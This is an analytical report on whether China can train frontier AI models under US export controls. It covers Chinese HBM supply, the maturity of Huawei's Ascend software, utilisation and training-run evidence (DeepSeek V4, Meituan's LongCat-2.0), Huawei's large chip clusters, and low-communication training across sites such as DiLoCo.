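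On 28 October Reuters reported that CXMT would begin limited production within two months, although only 20 to 30 per cent of its HBM3E was usable, compared with about 70 per cent at SK Hynix. In tests, CXMT's HBM3E performed more like HBM3. Matching SK Hynix's yield would roughly triple CXMT's output from the same wafers, so reducing defects could matter as much as building new factories. Chinese chip designers are buying the memory despite its high price because they cannot get enough elsewhere. Huawei and three competitors have raised their AI chip prices by 20 to 50 per cent as memory costs have risen.

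CXMT also has a financial reason to expand HBM production slowly. A wafer of ordinary DRAM holds more than three times as many bits as a wafer of CXMT's HBM and earns a higher margin. A worldwide shortage lifted CXMT's operating margin to about 70 per cent in early 2026. Its prospectus for a stock market listing does not mention HBM. Wang and colleagues expect the company to expand HBM production anyway, because they think the Chinese government will press it to.

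The latest reports suggest that Epoch AI's figure for Chinese HBM in 2026 may be too high. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, writes that no Chinese maker produces HBM in volume yet, and that Huawei is shipping its own HBM without naming the supplier. But even if CXMT and XMC supplied none in 2026, Huawei's output would fall only from 880,000 to about 760,000 H100-equivalents. An overestimate of Chinese HBM would affect the forecasts for 2027 and 2028 more, because the stockpile will be gone by then.

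Huawei is also designing its own HBM. The design has twice the data-pin density of the chips that Samsung and SK Hynix now mass-produce, according to *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (TechNode, 2026). *Huawei claims it has designed its way around HBM* (Peddie, 2026) reports that the design's connection is 4,096 bits wide, twice the width of HBM4's, the newest generation on sale, and that Huawei researchers will present the design in February 2027. Bandwidth is the width of the connection multiplied by the speed of each wire, so the design could match HBM4's bandwidth with wires half as fast. That would suit China's slower memory dies, but a factory would still have to bond five layers of them with few defects. In early December, Huawei asked prospective buyers of the Ascend 960DT to supply their own HBM, so the chip could reach few customers even if it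 launches on time.

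## Software maturity and training on Chinese chips

The fourth premise of the controls is that Huawei's software is too immature for developers to get much of the rated performance of its chips. The software gap has narrowed faster than the gap in chips. In 2025, Huawei's own engineers could not get a DeepSeek training run to finish on Ascend chips. In June 2026, Meituan, a food-delivery company, released a very large model that it said it had trained entirely on Chinese chips.

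### What the software consists of

Most developers write a model in PyTorch, an open-source framework, as a series of mathematical operations. Each operation needs a kernel, a small program that carries it out on the chip. A fast kernel splits the data into tiles that fit in the small memory beside the arithmetic circuits, and fetches the next tile while the circuits process the current one. The best tile size differs from chip to chip, so engineers who tuned a kernel for the H100 have to start again for an Ascend. The core of an Ascend chip has one unit for multiplying tables of numbers, another for simpler arithmetic and a third for moving data, and a good kernel uses all three at once.

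Besides kernels, a chip's software includes a compiler that turns the program into instructions for the chip, a communication library that passes results between chips, and profiling tools that show how long each part of the program takes. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026), a field study of Ascend, describes Huawei's versions of most of these tools.

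| Part | Nvidia | Huawei |
|---|---|---|
| Ready-made kernels | CUDA libraries | CANN operator library |
| Communication between chips | NCCL | HCCL |
| Connection to PyTorch | Part of PyTorch | torch_npu, an add-on |
| vLLM, a popular program for serving models | The main version | vLLM-Ascend, a separate plug-in |
| Profiling | Nsight | msProf |

Because the plug-in is separate, its developers have to rewrite large parts of vLLM for Ascend and keep up with changes to the original. The field study found that the Ascend version has only some of the features available on Nvidia chips, and which ones it has depends on the release.

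Maturity also includes accurate manuals and engineers who know the system. CUDA dates from 2007 and CANN from 2018 or 2019. In July 2025 Epoch AI reported that developers often called CANN unstable and poorly documented, with frequent crashes. Huawei compensated by sending teams of engineers to Baidu, Tencent and iFlytek to move those companies' CUDA training code to CANN.

Some of the difficulty came from the chips' design. Older Ascend chips apply one instruction to a whole block of numbers at a time, which saves silicon but makes them hard to program. CUDA programmers write instructions for a single thread, and an Nvidia GPU runs thousands of copies. The Ascend 950 adds hardware support for this style of programming. Epoch AI notes that this support takes up space on a die that Huawei was trying to shrink.

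### Utilisation and running time

Software affects the sum in two places:

delivered computing power = rated power × utilisation × share of time running

Utilisation is the share of a cluster's rated speed that does useful work. Crashes, restarts and repeated work reduce output further. A cluster with 30 per cent utilisation that makes progress 60 per cent of the time delivers 18 per cent of its rated computing power.

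The best public measurements for Ascend come from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute's *SLAI T-Rex* (2026). The institute's engineers took DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a finished model with 1.6 trillion parameters (the numerical settings that training adjusts), and trained it further on Ascend 910C chips. With the publicly available setup, utilisation was 11.67 per cent. They then divided the work differently among the chips, coordinated the chips better with the ordinary processors beside them, and rewrote slow kernels. Utilisation nearly tripled to 34.22 per cent on the same hardware, while Huawei hopes for a doubling from a new generation of chips.

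In their breakdown of the time, communication between chips accounted for 52 per cent. In the remainder, the standard kernels for matrix multiplication kept the matrix unit busy more than 90 per cent of the time. The kernels for sparse attention, a technique that lets DeepSeek's model look at only selected parts of a long text, were much less efficient. They took about a quarter of the non-communication time and spent most of that fetching scattered data while the arithmetic circuits sat idle. CANN was therefore efficient for operations that every model has used for years, but not for one that DeepSeek had recently introduced. Frontier developers change their designs often, so they run into this problem more than anyone else.

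### The 2025 forecast and two early training runs

In July 2025 Epoch AI expected Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training, when they could get them, for "at least the next few years". Of 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024, more than 90 per cent had been trained on Western hardware. ByteDance and Tencent planned to use Huawei's chips for inference and save their Nvidia chips for training. Epoch AI thought training on Chinese chips was possible but more expensive.

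DeepSeek's attempt to train R2, the planned successor to R1, fits that forecast. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek could not complete a training run on Ascend chips, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia. The failure concerns the last factor in the formula, since high utilisation does not help if the run keeps breaking down.

Huawei had more success training its own model, Pangu Ultra. It reported 30 per cent utilisation on roughly 6,000 Ascend processors, according to *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026). But the cluster was small by frontier standards, and Huawei designed the chips, the software and the model, so its engineers could adapt each to the others. An outside developer with an unusual model would have had a harder time.

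### DeepSeek V4

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in April 2026 and said it had optimised the model for Huawei's Ascend chips. That statement covers inference, but how much the chips contributed to training is less clear, because training includes two different stages. In pre-training, the model processes trillions of words of text, which takes most of the computing power. Post-training then improves its behaviour, partly by having it write many answers and rewarding the good ones. Writing those answers is inference, which suits Ascend chips better.

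Reports conflict on whether DeepSeek used Chinese chips to train V4. Reuters reported that DeepSeek did some of the training on Huawei's Ascend chips, without saying which stage, as Cunningham notes. Shen (2026), in *Meituan debuts China's biggest AI model trained on local chips*, wrote that V4-Pro relied on Chinese chips only for inference. Both could be roughly right if the Ascend work was post-training. Nothing public shows that DeepSeek pre-trained V4 on Ascend chips. DeepSeek's technical paper, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes checking that new kernels matched hand-written CUDA versions bit for bit, which suggests that Nvidia hardware was still the standard during development.

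Other teams have post-trained V4 on Ascend. In June the Shenzhen government announced that a cluster of 1,000 Ascend 910Cs had adjusted all 1.6 trillion of the model's parameters (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) treats this as progress but notes that Chinese chipmakers were still struggling with training.

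DeepSeek's capacity for inference now depends mainly on how many chips it has. In a leaked transcript of a meeting with investors, its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly said the company had an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei chips. Cunningham estimates that this many chips could process 11 to 17 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day if they ran mostly V4-Flash, the smaller version. If every user wanted V4-Pro, they could process only 3 to 5 trillion. Demand for DeepSeek's paid services was probably 3 to 10 trillion tokens a day.

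### LongCat-2.0

Meituan went further than DeepSeek. Its model card, *LongCat-2.0*, states that both the full training run and the large-scale service use only "AI ASIC superpods", which are groups of specialised AI chips. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters, but as a mixture of experts it uses only about 48 billion of them for each token. Meituan trained it on more than 35 trillion tokens. The company did not name the chipmaker, but it credited Huawei's communication library, HCCL, with making training more stable, as Shen reported.

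Cunningham worked out whether the account is plausible. Training takes about six operations for each active parameter and token. Two of them process the token, and the other four calculate how to adjust the parameter. The total is:

6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 10²⁵ operations

This estimate leaves out some computation, such as attention, so it is accurate only to within an order of magnitude. If the model used all its parameters for every token, the total would be 33 times as large.

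To convert this into days, Cunningham assumed chips of the Ascend 910B class. Epoch AI lists the 910B at 376 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so 50,000 of them are rated at about 1.9 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. Cunningham used Pangu Ultra's utilisation of 30 per cent and assumed that the chips would make progress between 40 and 75 per cent of the time. His central estimate of 33 days implies a share of a little over 60 per cent. The run would take about 52 days at 40 per cent and 28 days at 75 per cent.

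Meituan's figures are consistent with that estimate. The company reported a steady rate of more than a trillion tokens a day, according to *训练全程由国产芯片完成，美团万亿级参数大模型 LongCat-2.0 发布*, a Chinese report of the launch (杨, 2026). At that rate, training on 35 trillion tokens would take at most 35 days, and the cluster would have delivered about 18 per cent of its rated computing power. We can't tell from the rate how much of the loss came from low utilisation and how much from breakdowns. If the "steady" rate leaves out days with breakdowns, utilisation was closer to 18 per cent than to 30. Meituan also said it had cut daily failures by more than 70 per cent and raised utilisation 1.5-fold, but these figures are hard to interpret without starting points.

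It is unclear which chip Meituan used. Cunningham chose the 910B because Meituan said its chips had less memory than Nvidia's H800, which has 80 gigabytes, while the 910C has 128. xyzlabs' *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs* explains that others think it was the 910C because each of that chip's two dies has its own 64 gigabytes, less than the H800's 80. Meituan's superpods also contain up to 48 machines. With eight 910Cs per machine, a full superpod would have 384 chips, the same number as Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system.

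If Meituan counted dies, it used about 25,000 910Cs, which have the same rated computing power as 50,000 910Bs, and the estimate does not change. If it used 50,000 complete 910Cs, the cluster had twice the rated computing power and delivered only about 9 per cent of it. In either case, the chips' design was probably more domestic than their parts, since many 910-series chips contain TSMC dies and South Korean memory. LongCat is therefore good evidence about Chinese software and engineering, but much weaker evidence about Chinese manufacturing.

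No outsider has confirmed the training run, but the published numbers are consistent with each other and anyone can download the resulting model, which works. Meituan reports that it never had to restart from an earlier checkpoint. To achieve this, its engineers wrote kernels that give identical results every time, so that they could identify a faulty chip by its different result. They also built systems that detect failures and restart the work automatically. A year after the R2 failure, Meituan, which does not make chips, was able to keep a very large Ascend-type cluster running for about a month.

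This doesn't refute Epoch AI's forecast, which was about what developers prefer. Cunningham finds that DeepSeek and Moonshot, another leading Chinese developer, still seem to keep Nvidia chips for their most important training runs. But the controls depend on what Chinese developers can do without Nvidia, which has changed.

### How many Ascend chips equal one Nvidia chip

Liang reportedly told investors that his 16,000 Huawei chips were worth about 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Cunningham compared Huawei's Ascend chips with Nvidia's GB300, which pairs the B300 with an ordinary processor, and found that the ratio depends on the workload.

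| What the comparison measures | Ascend chips per GB300 | What the figure rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Memory capacity and bandwidth | About 2 | Specifications of the Ascend 950DT |
| Arithmetic in the same number format | About 5 | Specifications of the Ascend 950DT |
| Inference | 3–5 | Cunningham's model; Liang's leaked figure of 4 is similar |
| Training a frontier model | 8–10 | Cunningham's model, using Huawei's reported 30 per cent utilisation |

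The two most important ratios are the least certain. Both come from one analyst's model, and the training figure also relies on a company's claim about its own product. The pattern is still plausible, because generating answers depends mostly on memory, where Nvidia's lead is smallest. Training depends more on arithmetic, and one slow or broken machine can hold up thousands of others.

Nvidia's advantage in training is 1.6 to 2 times its advantage in arithmetic. This extra factor measures what Huawei loses through less mature software, communication delays and breakdowns. Nvidia's chips double in speed every 1.43 years, so the factor adds 12 to 17 months to Huawei's hardware lag of about four years. If it applied to all of Huawei's 2026 chips, their output would fall from nearly 4 per cent of Nvidia's on paper to about 2 per cent for training. For inference, the figure of nearly 4 per cent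 is about right and may be too low.

Cunningham also estimated what a larger run would require, using the example of Kimi K3, a Moonshot model that uses 104 billion parameters for each token. With the same amount of training data as LongCat, it would need a little over twice as much computation as LongCat did. A cluster of 50,000 Ascend 950DTs could do this in about 49 days, with a range of 33 to 146 days depending on utilisation and breakdowns. The same number of GB300s would need about five days. A Chinese developer willing to wait 90 days would need only 27,000 Ascend chips.

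The final training run may be a fifth or less of the whole effort, because developers first test many designs and datasets on smaller models. Cunningham therefore estimates that a mostly domestic K3-scale programme would need 50,000 to 100,000 chips for much of a year. Huawei should make about 320,000 950DTs in 2026 if the estimates of its memory supply are right. That would be enough for a few programmes of this size if nobody used the chips for anything else.

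K3 still needed only about a quarter of the 10²⁶ operations above which a 2023 US executive order required developers to report a training run. At LongCat's pace, Meituan's cluster would take about 11 months to reach that threshold. A developer can wait three months for a model, but in 11 months its rivals may release two or three new ones.

DeepSeek's V5 may be the next test of training on Chinese chips. DeepSeek reportedly plans to train the model on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to a Chinese newspaper that cited industry sources (TechNode, *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026). Li's *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (2026) says the Ascend 950 would be the main training chip, with training in 2027. Liang told investors he expected the first training chips from Huawei as early as the fourth quarter of 2026, according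 to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*. If V5 finishes training on Ascend, DeepSeek will have pre-trained its flagship model without Nvidia, after having to give up such an attempt in 2025.

### Feedback from developers

Huawei can catch up with Nvidia in software even while Nvidia improves, because utilisation, the share of its rated power that a chip delivers, cannot exceed 100 per cent and in practice stays far below it. Nvidia can, however, keep making faster chips. If Huawei matched Nvidia's utilisation, the training ratio would fall only from 8–10 to about 5, and the rest of the gap would be hardware.

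Demanding users can help a chipmaker catch up. When an AI developer runs a new model, it finds slow kernels and libraries that crash. The chipmaker fixes them, which benefits every later user, and can use what it learned to design the next chip. Epoch AI attributes much of Nvidia's software lead to this cycle. Chinese developers who can't get enough Nvidia chips now have a strong reason to do the same work for Huawei. They also publish more of their code and designs than American companies do, and Huawei has opened many parts of CANN so that outsiders can fix them.

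DeepSeek has done the most visible work. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) describes its release, on 30 September 2026, of Ascend versions of several of its main software libraries, including those for matrix multiplication, attention and communication between chips. One release adds Ascend support to TileLang, the language in which DeepSeek already wrote its Nvidia kernels. Its engineers can now write kernels for both makers' chips in one language and leave more of the chip-specific detail to the compiler. In early December DeepSeek also published the code it uses to serve V4.1 Flash to customers on Ascend, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026).

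Analysts disagree about how mature Huawei's software is. Epoch AI considers CANN years behind CUDA and the feedback cycle still in its early stages. Shan and Patel call Huawei's software ecosystem "already mature and well developed" and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on it by 2027 or 2028. They may have different users in mind. A company that writes its own kernels can get good results from Ascend today, but a smaller team that wants to run downloaded software as is will more often find features missing.

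DeepSeek released the V4 preview in April, and by July the Shenzhen institute had nearly tripled utilisation. If that is typical, Ascend users reach a decent speed on a new design within a few months of its release. However, the work has to start again with each new design, and it doesn't carry over to other Chinese chips. Cambricon, which shipped an estimated 142,000 AI chips in 2025, and Huawei's smaller rivals all have their own software, so Huawei gets no feedback on CANN from developers who choose those chips instead.

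### AI systems that write kernels

AI could reduce the expert labour each new design requires. Writing kernels suits AI agents because a computer can check the result. The agent writes a kernel, compiles it, compares its output with a version known to be correct, measures its speed and tries again. The main difficulty is a lack of examples, because models have been trained on a great deal of public CUDA code but far less code for Ascend.

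Researchers have tried several ways around this. *From Experience to Expertise* (2026) describes agents that remember what worked on earlier kernels and use it for later ones. The agents can run Huawei's profiling tools on their own to find out why a kernel is slow. They use models including DeepSeek-V4-Flash and two versions of GLM-5, which run on Ascend 910Cs, so Chinese models running on Chinese chips are writing software for those chips. *AscendCraft* (2026) uses a simpler intermediate language and then translates it into Ascend code.

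In Shenzhen, AI-written kernels contributed to the rise in utilisation. The institute built an agent, AuraKernel, to speed up V4's slowest kernels. It uses a mathematical solver to choose tile sizes, which saves much trial and error. But *SLAI T-Rex* attributes the overall improvement to three kinds of change, only one of which was better kernels. Communication took more than half of the time at the start, so even perfect kernels could not have doubled the speed unless the engineers also reduced the waiting between chips.

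Agents are also less helpful with breakdowns. An agent can test a kernel on one chip in minutes, but it has very few chances to learn from a fault that appears once a week among 50,000 chips. AI tools should therefore raise utilisation sooner than they raise uptime, and it was on uptime that the R2 attempt failed.

Nvidia's customers can use the same tools, and their software also has room for improvement. Epoch AI cites tests in which a GB300 produced 1,920 tokens per second with one serving program and 9,228 with another. AI agents will narrow the gap only if they improve Ascend software more than they improve Nvidia's. They probably will for ordinary kernels, because CUDA experts have already done most of that work by hand. This is less certain for new model designs, where neither company has a finished kernel and agents can draw on far more examples for Nvidia's chips.

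## Joining many chips, in one place or across several

The fifth premise of the controls is that many weak or scattered chips can't substitute for better ones, because training needs too much communication for them to work well together. Meituan, however, trained LongCat on tens of thousands of Chinese chips. Huawei has largely solved the communication problem inside a single data centre, though its solution uses a lot of power and equipment. Google had found a way around the problem between data centres by 2023. Both solutions let a country use more of its chips on one model, but neither increases the number of chips it has.

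### Why chips have to exchange data

In each training step, the chips process a batch of text, work out a gradient (a list of small corrections, one for every parameter) and adjust the model. The simplest way to share this work is data parallelism, in which several groups of chips each hold a full copy of the model and process a different part of the batch. The groups have to average their gradients before the next step to keep the copies identical. According to *A Link Budget for Learning* (Reddy, 2026), developers normally train large models in one data centre because the groups must exchange gradients at every step.

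A frontier model is too big for one chip, so developers also divide each copy. Tensor parallelism splits every large multiplication among several chips, which must combine their partial results before the next layer can start. A model with 100 layers needs about 400 of these exchanges for each batch, and the chips wait during every one unless they have other work. Pipeline parallelism gives each group of chips a few layers, and each group passes only its results to the next, which takes much less traffic. In a mixture-of-experts model, the chips also send each token to the chips that hold the right experts, which then send back the results.

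Developers therefore put tensor and expert parallelism on the fastest links, between neighbouring chips, and leave data parallelism for the slowest. Weak chips make this harder because the same job needs more of them, so more data has to move. The 2022 rule used link speed as a criterion for this reason, although DeepSeek later showed with its cluster of H800s that good engineering could do a lot with slow links.

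Communication also limits the size of a training run. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that, with present technology and at most three months of training, runs above 2 × 10²⁸ operations become inefficient because moving the data takes longer than the arithmetic. Slower chips should lower that limit, but 2 × 10²⁸ operations is about 2,000 times the size of LongCat's run, so Chinese developers will run short of chips long before they reach the limit.

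### Nvidia's racks and Huawei's SuperPoDs

A scale-up domain is a group of chips wired together so closely that they can work almost as one machine. Nvidia builds small, very fast domains, and Huawei builds much larger ones. Epoch AI, the source of the table's figures, thinks scale-up domains are arguably where Huawei competes best.

| System | Chips | Link speed per chip, each way | Network | Availability |
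|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia NVL72 (Blackwell) | 72 | 0.9 TB/s | Uniform | Shipping |
| Nvidia NVL72 (Rubin) | 72 | 1.8 TB/s | Uniform | Second half of 2026 |
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | 0.4 TB/s | Uniform | Shipping |
| Huawei Atlas 950 SuperPoD | 8,192 | 1.0 TB/s into the network | Tiered | Late 2026 |
| Nvidia NVL576 (Rubin Ultra) | 576 | 1.8 TB/s | Copper within racks, optical between them | 2028 |

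In a uniform network, every chip can send data at full speed at the same time, whichever chip the data is going to. Nvidia's network is uniform only within a rack of 72 chips. Outside the rack, a Blackwell chip's link speed drops to a ninth, so software has to keep the heaviest traffic inside it. CloudMatrix 384 uses optical links to extend a uniform network across 16 racks. Each of its 910C chips has less than half the link speed of a Blackwell chip, but is only about a third as fast at arithmetic, so it also has less data to send.

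Huawei could not keep the network uniform across 8,192 chips. The SuperPoD connects 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod of 1,024 chips, and eight pods through another layer of switches. Neighbouring chips have short, fast connections, while data for a distant chip passes through shared links that may be congested. The 1 TB/s figure is the rate at which a chip can send data into the network, and the data may reach a distant chip much more slowly. Epoch AI notes that Huawei has not published the measurements that would show how much more slowly, such as the bandwidth between the two halves of the system.

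Comparing the 8,192 chips in a full Huawei SuperPoD with the 72 in an Nvidia rack overstates Huawei's lead. At 8-bit precision, the SuperPoD has the rated speed of about 1,800 B300s, or 25 Nvidia racks, so a fairer comparison is with 25 racks joined by the slower network Nvidia uses between racks. Nvidia should do better on tensor parallelism, which fits within a rack, but Huawei may do better when the work spreads over more than 72 chips.

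The best example of such work is wide expert parallelism, which spreads the experts of a large model over hundreds of chips. Each chip holds fewer experts, and the system can use the combined memory of all the chips. The messages between chips are very small (Huawei says 96 per cent of them are two bytes long), so performance depends more on how many messages a chip can handle per second than on the bandwidth of its links. This suits the SuperPoD if the software keeps most of the traffic local.

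More chips also mean more breakdowns. Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, a paper from Google, use a simple relation:

time between failures in the cluster = time between failures of one chip / number of chips

If each chip failed once a year, a deliberately harsh assumption, a cluster of 10,000 B300s would have a failure every 53 minutes. Matching its 8-bit speed would take 45,000 Ascend 950s, which would have a failure about every 12 minutes. Large domains also need more switches and optical modules, which can fail too. Meituan managed its failures well enough to train LongCat in about a month, so good engineering can limit the disruption.

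Another drawback is higher power use. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that CloudMatrix 384 drew 3.9 times as much power as a rack of Nvidia's GB200s while calculating less than twice as fast, so each operation took about 2.3 times as much energy. A country with plenty of electricity can accept higher power use more easily than a shortage of chips.

It is harder to say how much computing power Huawei loses by joining so many chips. Cunningham puts Huawei's extra losses in training at a factor of 1.6 to 2, which is a rough upper limit because it also covers software and breakdowns. A loss of up to half is serious but hardly prevents frontier training. Epoch AI is more cautious about the SuperPoD, because there is too little evidence from real workloads to show that it makes up for weaker chips. The size of Huawei's systems is also a temporary advantage, because Nvidia plans to enlarge its domains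 to 576 chips in 2028 and may go to 1,152 with the Feynman generation.

### Linking sites with faster fibre

Suppose a developer splits the training of a model with 100 billion parameters between two sites. At 2 bytes per parameter, the gradient takes up 200 gigabytes, or 1,600 gigabits. A link of 100 gigabits per second takes 16 seconds to send the gradient in one direction. If the computing for each step takes 5 seconds and the chips then wait for the exchange, they sit idle for three-quarters of the time. The developer can build a faster link or exchange data less often. Exchanging every 100 steps cuts the average delay to 0.16 seconds per step, or about 3 per cent of the total time.

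The distance between sites matters much less than the capacity of the link. A signal travels 1,000 km through optical fibre in about 5 milliseconds, which is negligible compared with a training step of several seconds.

The largest developers have mostly chosen faster links. Google trained the first Gemini models across several sites in 2023, exchanging gradients in the usual way, and OpenAI confirmed using several clusters for GPT-4.5, according to the technical reference page *multicluster training*. The page also quotes Microsoft as saying that its network between AI data centres carries up to 400 terabits per second, 4,000 times the capacity of the link in the example. In a test, NVIDIA trained a model with 340 billion parameters on 3,072 GPUs across two sites about 1,000 km apart, at over 96 per cent of single-site speed.

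These companies spread out mainly because they need more electricity than one place can provide. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* gives the example of five gigawatts, which is hard to find at a single American site. In Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, the research group worked out what a ten-gigawatt run would require if developers built data centres near 23 existing gas power plants in the eastern United States. The model would have 72 trillion parameters and the run would take 5 × 10²⁸ operations. The main steps are:

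1. To finish in about 100 days, the chips have to process each batch of 1.1 billion tokens in about 5 seconds.
2. To add no more than 5 per cent to the training time, the sites have to exchange their gradients in 0.25 seconds.
3. A signal takes 24 milliseconds to travel through the 4,800 km of fibre, which leaves most of the quarter-second for sending the data.
4. Neighbouring sites therefore need a link of about 6 million Gbit/s.
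5. The fibre and switches would cost about $410 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of building the data centres.

The cost estimate is the most important result, because it means that the cost of cables will hardly stop a company that can afford the chips. However, the run exceeds the ceiling of 2 × 10²⁸ operations in Epoch AI's other study partly because of two assumptions. Epoch AI assumes that the problem of coordinating chips within each site is already solved. It also extrapolates from smaller runs to a batch about 17 times as large as DeepSeek-V3's, and larger batches mean fewer exchanges.

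Power shortages at individual sites are probably less of a problem for China. Epoch AI notes that China has high-voltage lines capable of carrying over ten gigawatts, while the strongest American lines carry six or seven. Chinese developers have more reason to link sites if their chips are already scattered among many owners and places.

### DiLoCo: exchanging data less often

Without a fast link, developers can reduce the number of exchanges. Researchers at Google DeepMind introduced the best-known method, DiLoCo (short for Distributed Low-Communication), in 2023. Douillard and colleagues set out the algorithm, which repeats the following round:

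1. Every site starts with the same parameters, θ.
2. Each site m trains its own copy on its own data for H inner steps, using an ordinary training method, and ends with parameters θₘ.
3. Each site calculates how far its copy has moved, Δₘ = θ − θₘ, and sends the result.
4. The system averages the differences from all M sites: Δ = (Δ₁ + … + Δ_M) / M.
5. It then makes an outer update, θ_new = OuterOpt(θ, Δ), which treats the average difference as if it were a gradient. All sites start the next round from θ_new.

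DiLoCo's outer update uses Nesterov momentum, which carries over part of the movement from earlier rounds. This produces much better models than setting the new parameters to the average of all the sites' copies. The method only approximates ordinary training, because during the inner steps each site trains on its own data without corrections from the other sites.

With H = 100, the sites send a hundredth as much data as in ordinary training, but they send it all at once at the end of each round. Streaming DiLoCo, from 2025, divides the parameters into fragments and sends them at different times while the chips keep computing. It also shortens each number to 4 bits. In the example with 100 billion parameters, 4-bit numbers would cut each exchange from 16 seconds to 4, and the chips would not have to stop for it.

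Reddy tested how much precision the exchange needs by simulating the fibre link. On a very small task, 5 bits per number were enough, and sending 5 bits instead of 16 tripled the number of updates that a 1,000 km link could carry. Even 1 bit was enough during an early stretch of training on a small language model. These figures are not a sound basis for designing a frontier run, because the language model had only 70 million parameters and was far from fully trained, and Reddy lists the precision needed late in training as unmeasured.

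Mixture-of-experts models get less benefit from DiLoCo than the example suggests. The computing for each token depends only on the active parameters, but the sites have to exchange all the parameters. A model of LongCat's size (1.6 trillion parameters) would need 256 seconds to exchange them over the 100 Gbit/s link at 2 bytes per parameter, which is 2.6 seconds per step even with 100 steps between exchanges. Most leading Chinese developers build this kind of model, so they would need faster links, fewer bits per parameter or more steps between exchanges.

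### What the experiments found

The figures for the early low-communication runs come mainly from Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), and those for Google's latest run come from Douillard's *Decoupled DiLoCo* (2026).

| Run | Parameters | Where the chips were | Exchange | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First DiLoCo paper, 2023 | Up to 400 million | 8 separate groups | Every 500 steps | Slightly worse model at most |
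| INTELLECT-1, 2024 | 10 billion | Contributors' machines, over the internet | Every 100 steps | Chips computing 84 per cent of the time |
| Nvidia's test, 2025 | 340 billion | 2 sites, about 1,000 km apart | Every step | Over 96 per cent of single-site speed |
| Google's Decoupled DiLoCo, 2026 | 12 billion | 4 US regions, linked at 2–5 Gbit/s | One small fragment at a time | Over 20 times as fast as ordinary methods |

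The largest model in the table was trained in the ordinary way over a fast connection. The low-communication runs trained much smaller models, and Google's, with 12 billion parameters, is less than a hundredth the size of LongCat. These runs show that slow links are no obstacle at that size, but they are much weaker evidence about a frontier model.

Decoupled DiLoCo also deals with failures. In earlier versions, all sites had to finish a round together, so one broken site held up the rest. In the new version, sites send fragments to a central program, which combines whatever has arrived after a short grace period while the sites keep training. Douillard and colleagues tested it on a 5-billion-parameter model by simulating the failures of a cluster of 1.2 million chips. With eight separate groups, the cluster spent 88 per cent of its time on useful work, compared with 58 per cent for ordinary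 training that could drop broken machines and continue. Average scores on text tests were practically the same, at 69.8 and 69.7. A country that relies on many weak chips would benefit more from this than a country with fewer, stronger chips.

Sources disagree about how much computing power DiLoCo wastes. Epoch AI, citing a 2025 study of how the method scales, reports that going from one site to eight has the same effect as cutting computing power by a factor of 1.5. A simple extrapolation to 10,000 sites gives a factor of 6. Douillard and colleagues found no clear loss of quality with eight groups and models of up to 9 billion parameters, and report that the method compares better with ordinary training as models grow. If the loss shrinks with model size, it may be small for a frontier model. But if the factor of 1.5 holds, a developer with eight sites loses a third of its computing power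 in exchange for needing less bandwidth between them, which is a poor trade for a country with enough fibre and too few chips.

Post-training is easier to spread across sites. Machines at many sites can generate answers with a slightly outdated version of the model, while one central cluster scores the answers and updates the parameters. Prime Intellect, a start-up, used over 800 machines this way to train INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters. The machines that generated answers used four times as much computing power as those that updated the model. A Chinese developer could generate answers on scattered Ascend chips, which are well suited to that task, and keep its Nvidia chips together for the updates.

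### Chinese sites and mixed chips

China Telecom, a state-owned operator, has run some of the best-documented Chinese trials of training a model across sites. In one, 1,024 GPUs in two data centres trained a 175-billion-parameter model, the size of GPT-3, over a 120 km network in the Tianjin area, according to Developing Telecoms and MEA Tech Watch's *China Telecom Deploys 800G/λ and C+L Technologies to Power Distributed Training*. Developing Telecoms also reports a later pilot over 500 km with a 177-billion-parameter model. *Real-World Validation of Long-Haul Cross-Datacenter Network for Large Language Model Training*, by researchers from China Telecom and Huawei, describes tests of this kind.

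The 120 km trial also showed that ordinary training is fragile over a long link. Losing one of the optical channels cut computing efficiency by more than 40 per cent, and a fibre break lasting more than a tenth of a second could stop training. China Telecom therefore built the network to reroute traffic within 50 milliseconds. DiLoCo tolerates disruption much better. In Reddy's small simulation, sites could miss 2 per cent of the exchanges with no measurable harm.

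These trials show that Chinese operators can build links good enough for training. The trials used a model design from 2020 to test the network, so they are not evidence that a Chinese developer has trained a competitive model across distant sites. China Telecom also says that its Xirang platform can coordinate computing across regions, find faults within seconds and recover within minutes, but these are product claims that only a finished model would confirm.

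Combining chips from different makers could be more useful to China than combining distant sites, because its stock includes several generations of Nvidia chips as well as chips from Huawei, Cambricon and others. In ordinary training, the slowest chip limits the speed of the whole cluster and all the chips need compatible communication software, so a cluster that mixes Nvidia and Huawei chips takes a lot of special engineering.

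DiLoCo reduces both problems because each group of chips trains separately and exchanges only parameters. Google tested this on two types of its own chips, using a model with 2 billion parameters. The slowest groups were 18 per cent slower than the fastest, and the researchers added a further 10 per cent of variation. When every group waited for all the others, the chips did useful work 84 per cent of the time. With the grace period this rose to 100 per cent, and the model scored about as well on tests. Removing the grace period kept the chips just as busy, but the average score on image tests fell from 37.6 to 25.7.

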